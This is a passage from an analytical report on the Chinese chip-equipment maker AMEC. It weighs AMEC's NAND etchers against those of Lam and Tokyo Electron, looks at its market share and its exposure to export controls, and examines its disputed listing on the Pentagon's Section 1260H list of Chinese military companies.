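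The digest doesn't name the customer or the process step. Brokers also get much of their information from AMEC, so their agreement with it is little independent confirmation. Having passed validation, the successor is about where the UD-RIE was before 2024 and has yet to enter volume production.

胡 and colleagues also report a ratio of 140:1 for AMEC's second-generation ICP etcher, but in 3D DRAM, a future kind of working memory with stacked cells. The materials and the feature's shape may both differ from those in NAND, so the result does not show that AMEC can etch a 140:1 hole through the oxide and nitride of a NAND stack.

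### Lam's and Tokyo Electron's cold etchers

Lam Research of California has long led in etching NAND channel holes, and Tokyo Electron of Japan is its main challenger. 王 and 童 think both companies may have reached aspect ratios of 100:1 or more, and conclude that Chinese toolmakers are behind but catching up.

Lam introduced Cryo 3.0, its third generation of cold etching, in July 2024. The company claims that it etches two and a half times as fast as conventional methods and makes holes up to 10 µm deep whose width varies by less than 0.1% from top to bottom. Tokyo Electron presented its own method, aimed at chips with more than 400 layers, in June 2023. It reported etching 10 µm deep in 33 minutes, using gases with 84% less global-warming effect than those in the previous process. A hole 10 µm deep and 100 nm wide has an aspect ratio of 100:1, in line with the brokers' estimate.

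These figures also come from the manufacturers, and the two companies chose different measures, so we can't use them to determine which machine is better. They do cover speed and shape, and AMEC has published no comparable numbers on either for its successor tool. Both matter because a machine that can etch a 90:1 hole is less useful if it takes twice as long or the hole bows more.

Lam also has more production experience. It said in 2024 that chipmakers were already using nearly 1,000 of its chambers for cold etching in NAND production, out of more than 7,500 Lam chambers for deep dielectric etches. AMEC's cold etcher had only just reached a customer in 2026. The gap in aspect ratio (90 against about 100) therefore looks smaller than the gap in experience.

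### AMEC's tools at YMTC

YMTC has bought AMEC etchers. Before the American restrictions of 2022, it ordered much of its equipment through public tenders, and the published results include etcher contracts that AMEC won. The results don't show which machines YMTC now uses to etch the deepest holes.

The inference that YMTC uses the UD-RIE is strong but not certain. AMEC says its etchers are used in volume production of 3D NAND with more than 200 layers, and YMTC is the only Chinese company in 王 and 童's industry roadmap, which lists it at 232 layers. However, Samsung also makes NAND in China. YMTC's purchases also can't be determined from AMEC's reported orders. According to 中财网's November digest, NAND and DRAM together make up about 60% of AMEC's new orders, and DRAM orders are growing faster than the total.

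YMTC's parent company applied in August 2026 to sell shares in Shanghai. It wants to raise 33 billion yuan, mostly to upgrade its production lines, according to *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge* (Nordqvist, 2026). The exchange accepted the application on 21 August, which starts the review but does not approve the sale.

YMTC will need etchers to upgrade its lines, and brokers in 中财网's *长存IPO加速引爆设备链* (2026) expect AMEC and its Chinese rival Naura to win orders because their tools suit the work. This is a forecast, and YMTC could divide the money in many ways. A prospectus naming YMTC's main equipment suppliers would be better evidence, but the coverage of the filing by Nordqvist and 中财网 includes no such disclosure about AMEC.

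中财网 reports that YMTC had first-quarter revenue of 47 billion yuan, a gross margin of 77% and capacity utilization of 98%. YMTC's lines evidently make chips that sell, but these results are weak evidence of how well AMEC's machines perform, because high memory prices account for much of the margin and YMTC still owns foreign etchers from before the restrictions.

### Four degrees of replacement

An AMEC etcher replaces a Lam or Tokyo Electron machine when a chipmaker uses it for a step the foreign tool would otherwise have done and gets acceptable yield and cost. In headlines, "replacement" can mean anything from one such step to a factory with no foreign equipment.

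| Degree | What it requires | Evidence for AMEC in 3D NAND |
|---|---|---|
| Filling one step | The tool does one etch in volume production | Good, for deep holes and deep trenches |
| Becoming the default for a step | New capacity for that etch normally uses the tool | AMEC and brokers say so of the 60:1 etcher in China, but no chipmaker has confirmed it |
| Supplying a whole line | Suitable tools for every etch, with acceptable yield and speed | None public |
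| Doing so without foreign parts | The same, with no imported components in the machines | None public |

Partial replacement of Lam's tools doesn't guarantee further replacement. A fab might use AMEC tools for every deep trench and Lam tools for every channel hole. Or it might equip a new building with AMEC tools while Lam's keep running in the old one, in which case AMEC wins the new orders without displacing any installed tools.

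YMTC may be trying to do without foreign tools. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that the company planned a trial line using only Chinese equipment. That line would need deposition, lithography and inspection machines as well as etchers, and some of the etchers could come from Naura rather than AMEC.

### 95% of applications, 15% of the market

杨 reported in October 2026 that AMEC's etchers cover more than 95% of application needs. This means that AMEC has a machine for nearly every type of etch on its list, not that it can replace 95% of foreign etchers.

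AMEC's market share, which measures what customers buy, is much lower. In January 2026 TrendForce, citing ijiwei, put AMEC's share of the Chinese market at roughly 15%. Chinese etcher makers together had about 10%, apparently of the world market, so AMEC's worldwide share must be below that.

The Chinese figure survives a rough check. 王 and 童 forecast that mainland China would spend $52 billion on chip equipment in 2025. 中微公司's report puts wafer-making machines at about 80% of equipment spending, and etchers at about 22% of wafer-making machines worldwide:

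$52 billion × 0.80 × 0.22 ≈ $9.2 billion

AMEC sold 9.8 billion yuan of etchers that year. If the mainland accounted for 97% of those sales, as it did for AMEC's overall revenue, AMEC sold about $1.3 billion of etchers there, or 14–15% of the market. China's mix of machines may differ from the world's, but a share of 40 or 50% would be hard to reconcile with these numbers.

AMEC can cover most etch applications and still have a low share. Each type of etch counts once toward coverage, however many machines it needs. If a channel hole takes 60 minutes and a simple film etch takes two, the fab needs 30 times as many stations for the hole to process the same number of wafers. The 5% of applications that AMEC doesn't cover could also include some of the most valuable steps. Even where AMEC offers a suitable tool, a chipmaker may prefer the one it has already qualified.

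Very little evidence is available on yield and throughput, which would be the real test of AMEC's etchers. AMEC says that the production metrics of its 60:1 etcher are improving steadily, but does not give the share of working chips, wafers per hour or time between breakdowns. 第一财经's *中微公司：前三季度净利润41.34亿元，同比增长241.31%* (2026) relays AMEC's statement that several key etches for advanced memory are now in large-scale production. Use at that scale is some evidence that the tools work well, but it is weaker evidence in China, where customers often can't buy better ones. AMEC concedes in its annual report that Chinese chip equipment in general still trails foreign equipment in range, performance and capacity for volume production.

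Naura, a larger state-backed company in Beijing, is another Chinese replacement. It sells etchers along with deposition, cleaning and heat-treatment machines. Its etching business has traditionally been strongest in ICP tools for silicon and metal. Naura reported more than 8 billion yuan of etcher revenue in 2024, while AMEC had 7.3 billion, so AMEC is not clearly the bigger even in its main product. 王 and 童 point out that fabs usually want at least two suppliers for the same kind of machine. If foreign suppliers are unavailable, that leaves room for both companies.

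### How export controls opened the market

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for equipment going to Chinese fabs that make NAND with 128 or more layers, or certain advanced logic or DRAM chips. It also restricted Americans from supporting those fabs, and Lam pulled its engineers out of YMTC. Two months later the Commerce Department added YMTC to its Entity List, so exporting US-controlled goods to the company required a licence.

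Since July 2023, Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including some etchers, so Tokyo Electron could not simply take over Lam's advanced business in China. A 60:1 tool is well above the depth-to-width threshold in later US rules, which describe one controlled kind of dielectric etcher partly by its ability to make holes narrower than 100 nm and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide.

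YMTC could keep its existing foreign machines, but it had to turn to Chinese suppliers for much of its expansion. AMEC was developing a 60:1 etcher at the time. The controls gave AMEC a customer with a strong reason to tolerate early problems, and experience in production helps a supplier improve its machines. 王 and 童 expect that tighter limits on Lam, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials would help AMEC further.

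This makes AMEC's growth ambiguous as evidence of quality. When Lam can't get a licence, an order for AMEC shows only that its machine is good enough to use, not that the chipmaker preferred it to Lam's. Fabs with older processes can still buy from Lam, so AMEC does have to compete for their orders. Sales to these fabs are largely why Lam still made about a third of its revenue in China in its 2025 financial year.

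YMTC still faced outside supply-chain constraints in the second half of 2026. *长存控股闯关IPO* (周, 2026) lists them among the problems that the company's huge profits have not removed.

### Foreign parts inside Chinese machines

American export controls protect AMEC from competitors, but they also make its machines harder to build. Since October 2022 they have restricted exports of American parts and technology for making chip equipment in China. An etcher needs radio-frequency power supplies, vacuum pumps, valves that switch gas in a fraction of a second, and ceramic chucks that withstand the plasma. American and Japanese companies have long been strong in these components, and replacing one can change the etch enough that a customer has to repeat its tests.

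AMEC is vulnerable to supply disruptions because materials made up 89% of its production costs in 2025. It buys from more than 800 suppliers around the world, and the five largest, which it does not name, account for 27% of its purchases. AMEC says it uses several suppliers for key parts and is developing more in China, but it still describes its exposure to trade friction as considerable.

None of those figures measures the share of foreign parts in a UD-RIE. Even a count of Chinese-made components would leave some doubt, because a power supply assembled in China may contain imported transistors. A single part that AMEC can't replace can also delay a machine.

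## The dispute over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Besides export controls, AMEC has been affected by the US Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The department put AMEC on such a list in 2021 and again in 2024, and removed it both times.

### Who belongs on the list

The current list comes from Section 1260H of the US defence act for the 2021 financial year. A company belongs on it only if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States and provides commercial services, manufactures, produces or exports. It must also meet at least one of two further conditions:

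- It has the required ties to the Chinese military. In the 2024 version of the law, this meant that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), or another body under the commission that commands it, owned or controlled the company or had it as an agent.
- It is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian companies and technology to strengthen its armed forces.

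The second condition covers far more companies than the name of the list suggests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reproduced the 2024 version in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025). That version had eight categories of contributor, including companies that held a Chinese licence for military production, were affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), or had premises in a military-civil fusion zone. The last category covered any other company that the Secretary of Defense considered appropriate. A company could therefore meet the condition without making weapons or selling anything to the PLA.

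### What a listing does

News reports often confuse the Section 1260H list with two others.

| List | US department | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H list | Defense | The Pentagon's own purchases, and some other federal contracts and funding |
| Entity List | Commerce | Exports of US-controlled goods to the listed organisation, which need a licence |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Americans' trading in the listed company's public securities |

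The law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) explains that a Section 1260H listing does not by itself prohibit business with the company. The listing may raise the risk that the Treasury will list the company too. Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese chip tool maker AMEC sues US DoD over blacklist* mistakenly attributes the Treasury list's restrictions on American investment to the Section 1260H list.

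In 2024 being listed mainly damaged a company's reputation. It carried no specific sanctions but tended to discourage American firms from trading with the company, according to Bloomberg's *China’s AMEC Dropped From Pentagon Blacklist After Suing US* (2024). In January 2025 Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Updated List* (2025) still described the list as primarily "name and shame". Listing did have some legal effects, such as exclusion from Homeland Security contracts and certain Energy Department grants and loans.

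Being listed now has more serious consequences. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from buying directly from listed companies or companies they control. It also cannot give contracts to firms whose lobbyists work for a listed company. From 2027, contractors cannot supply the Pentagon with certain products that include listed companies' goods or services, according to Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance, and Best-Value Awards* (2026).

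AMEC sells etchers to chip factories, so losing the Pentagon as a customer would probably cost it little. A bigger risk is that American parts suppliers would avoid a listed company as a precaution.

### Two listings and two removals

*AMEC Sues US Pentagon Over ‘Chinese Military Company’ Label* (Liao, 2024) dates AMEC's first listing to 14 January 2021. The Pentagon listed the company under an older law, which covered "Communist Chinese military companies". AMEC submitted evidence against the listing in a petition to the Pentagon, which removed the company from the list on 3 June that year.

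The Pentagon announced the second listing on 31 January 2024 and published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 2 April. Some reports put it in February, which matches neither date.

AMEC asked the Pentagon to reverse this listing too, without success. On 14 August 2024 it sued in the federal district court in Washington to have the decision revoked, China Daily (2024) reported. Four months later the Pentagon removed AMEC and an investment firm, IDG Capital, from the list. The Federal Register published the *Notice of Removal of Designated Chinese Military Companies* (2024), dated 13 December, on 18 December.

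### From an award to a military company

The Pentagon gave no public reasons for its 2024 list, and the law did not require any until that December. Its reasons for listing AMEC are known mainly from press accounts of the company's complaint. According to AJOT's *Top Chinese chip gear maker sues Pentagon to void sanctions*, AMEC said Pentagon officials took months to answer a request for information and then cited an award from the MIIT. Data Center Dynamics adds that AMEC won the award in 2019 and called it the "single basis" for the listing.

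This is AMEC's account, but it is consistent with how the Pentagon treated Hesai, a Shanghai company on the same list that makes lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light. In a November 2023 memo, the Pentagon said it listed Hesai only because of its affiliation with the MIIT. It made no separate finding that Hesai contributed to China's defence industry, because it thought the affiliation was enough.

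Applied to AMEC, the argument would run like this:

1. AMEC operates in the United States and makes or exports goods.
2. The MIIT gave AMEC an award.
3. The award shows that AMEC is affiliated with the MIIT.
4. A company affiliated with the MIIT is a military-civil fusion contributor.
5. A military-civil fusion contributor necessarily contributes to China's defence industry.

AMEC acknowledges the award and, according to Liao, has a unit in the United States. The law treated companies affiliated with the MIIT as military-civil fusion contributors. The argument therefore depends on whether an award shows affiliation, and whether affiliation shows a contribution to the defence industry.

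An award alone is weak evidence of affiliation, because a ministry can honour a company that it doesn't own, direct or work with. An award for a joint project could be good evidence, because the law counted "research partnerships and projects" with the ministry as affiliation. But the press accounts of AMEC's complaint don't mention a joint project or what the award was for.

The Pentagon had run into trouble with similar evidence before. In 2021 it cited a state award to Xiaomi's founder as part of its case for listing the smartphone maker. A judge temporarily blocked the listing, and the government then agreed to remove the company. However, Xiaomi was listed under the older law, which did not mention military-civil fusion.

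State recognition matters more when it brings money. China's economic planning agency recognised the drone maker DJI as one of 1,636 National Enterprise Technology Centers. In August 2026 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's finding that DJI received state assistance through this recognition (Garcia, 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*). The evidence was a news article describing the tax breaks and cash subsidies such centres receive, and the court thought it reasonable to infer that DJI received them.

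That ruling concerned assistance, a separate category from affiliation. The Pentagon could have used it against AMEC only if AMEC's award had also brought benefits. AMEC received 124.4 million yuan in Chinese government subsidies in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics. But the law counted only assistance through science and technology programmes under China's military industrial planning, and ordinary industrial subsidies do not necessarily come from those programmes.

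It is also doubtful that affiliation shows a contribution to the defence industry. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the Pentagon's view that every military-civil fusion contributor automatically meets this requirement, because that reading would make the words "to the Chinese defense industrial base" redundant. The judge also rejected the Pentagon's alternative view that any product with both civilian and military uses is enough, since almost every product has some military use. Hesai's view that only military suppliers count was rejected too. Under the judge's test, a company contributes if it makes a product or technology with "substantial military application", even if the Chinese military doesn't use that company's version.

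It is unclear whether AMEC would meet that test. Modern weapons need chips, and factories can't make advanced chips without etchers. But an etcher is a machine for making a component, and a test that covered every indirect supplier of this kind would again include a large part of industry.

The test is not settled law either. An appeals court reversed the Hesai judgment in August 2026 for a different reason and did not rule on this question. In DJI's case, Garcia assumed without deciding that the Pentagon must show a separate contribution, because both sides agreed on that. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of DJI's contribution, and the trial court had upheld the finding on other grounds. The appeals court sent the issue back so the trial court could examine the classified explanation.

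### AMEC's objections and the government's side

AMEC denied any link to the PLA and, according to AJOT, said its leadership was mostly American. Its 2021 annual report identified Yin, its chairman, as a US national, and he had worked for Intel, Applied Materials and Lam before founding AMEC. This is some evidence that the PLA doesn't control AMEC, but it doesn't rebut the argument about the MIIT, because a company run by Americans can still take part in a Chinese ministry's projects.

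AMEC also argued that the Pentagon had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Hesai later won on this point in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). On 18 August 2026, Judge Garcia held that a listing harms a company's reputation and excludes it from some government contracts. The Pentagon therefore had to show Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision.

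The government argued that national security justified acting without notice, because a company that knew a listing was coming might hide its ties to the Chinese state, for example by moving assets into new entities. The court found this argument too general. Hesai already knew of the Pentagon's interest because it had been on the list before, and the government could not explain how a second warning would make evasion more likely.

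DJI had lost its own due process claim four days earlier because it argued instead that the listing had broadly shut it out of its business, although it still led the world drone market. AMEC would have had the same difficulty making that argument, since it kept shipping etchers in large numbers in 2024, the year it was on the list. Hesai's argument about government contracts would have suited AMEC better.

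At the Hesai trial, the US government's lawyer said the main concern behind the list was protecting the government's supply chain, more than China getting ahead militarily. That concern applies more easily to a sensor that might end up in a government vehicle than to an etcher in a Chinese chip factory, but the law's definition of a Chinese military company does not require the company's products to reach the US government.

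### What the removal proves

The removal notice gives only one reason, "based on current information". It doesn't say what the information was or whether the January decision had been a mistake.

No court is known to have ruled on the merits of AMEC's case. Law360's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. China et al v. U.S. Department of Defense* lists news of the filing but none of a judgment. Its removal from the list gave AMEC the main thing it had asked the court to order, so there may have been little left to decide. How the case formally ended is unconfirmed.

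The removal shows that by 13 December 2024 the Pentagon had decided AMEC should not be on the list. It does not establish whether AMEC has military ties or whether the lawsuit caused the change.

The contrast with Hesai suggests that the Pentagon's evidence against AMEC was weak. While Hesai's lawsuit was under way, the Pentagon gathered more evidence. In October 2024 it cancelled the original listing and immediately issued a new one, which gave four grounds instead of one for calling Hesai a military-civil fusion contributor. Two months later it removed AMEC from the list. The most likely explanation is that it had little evidence beyond the award that it wanted to defend in court, but the wording of the notice is also consistent with new facts about AMEC.

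### AMEC's current status

AMEC is not on the Section 1260H list that the Pentagon published on 10 June 2026 in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). It cannot have been on the January 2025 list either, because it isn't among the ten removals from that list. The Pentagon can add companies between annual lists, so the June list shows AMEC's status only as of its publication date.

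Two of AMEC's customers, SMIC and YMTC, are on the June list. The Pentagon says it listed SMIC because the company is indirectly owned by the body that oversees China's state-owned companies. It gives the same reason for YMTC, and adds that YMTC is indirectly affiliated with the MIIT and the agency that oversees China's defence industry. Under the law, supplying a listed company is not in itself a ground for listing.

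Although AMEC is not on the list, it might meet the current criteria for inclusion, which are broader than those in force when the Pentagon removed it. Amendments took effect on 23 December 2024, ten days after the date on the removal notice. Among other changes, they extended the criteria to companies that the Chinese government has named a "Single Champion", a title for leading manufacturers of a particular product. The Pentagon's only stated reason for including the solar company JA Solar in the June list is that it holds this title and a similar one, "Little Giant". If AMEC's 2019 award was of this kind, the Pentagon could now cite it without showing affiliation.

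DJI complained that Volkswagen and Nissan had the same state recognition but were not on the list. Garcia replied that the Pentagon need not investigate every comparable company before listing one. A company's absence from the list may therefore mean only that the Pentagon has not considered it, although the Pentagon did make a decision about AMEC in 2024.

AMEC's status on the Entity List is unconfirmed. In December 2024, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't removes China's chip toolmaker AMEC from the list* stated that AMEC remained on the Entity List, but Bloomberg's report on AMEC's removal from the Pentagon's list did not mention this. The Commerce Department had announced 140 additions to the Entity List on 2 December, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), so the Tom's Hardware claim may be a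 mix-up. Only the Commerce Department's official list can settle whether AMEC was on it then or is on it in December 2026. The controls on American parts for Chinese chipmaking equipment apply whether or not AMEC is listed.
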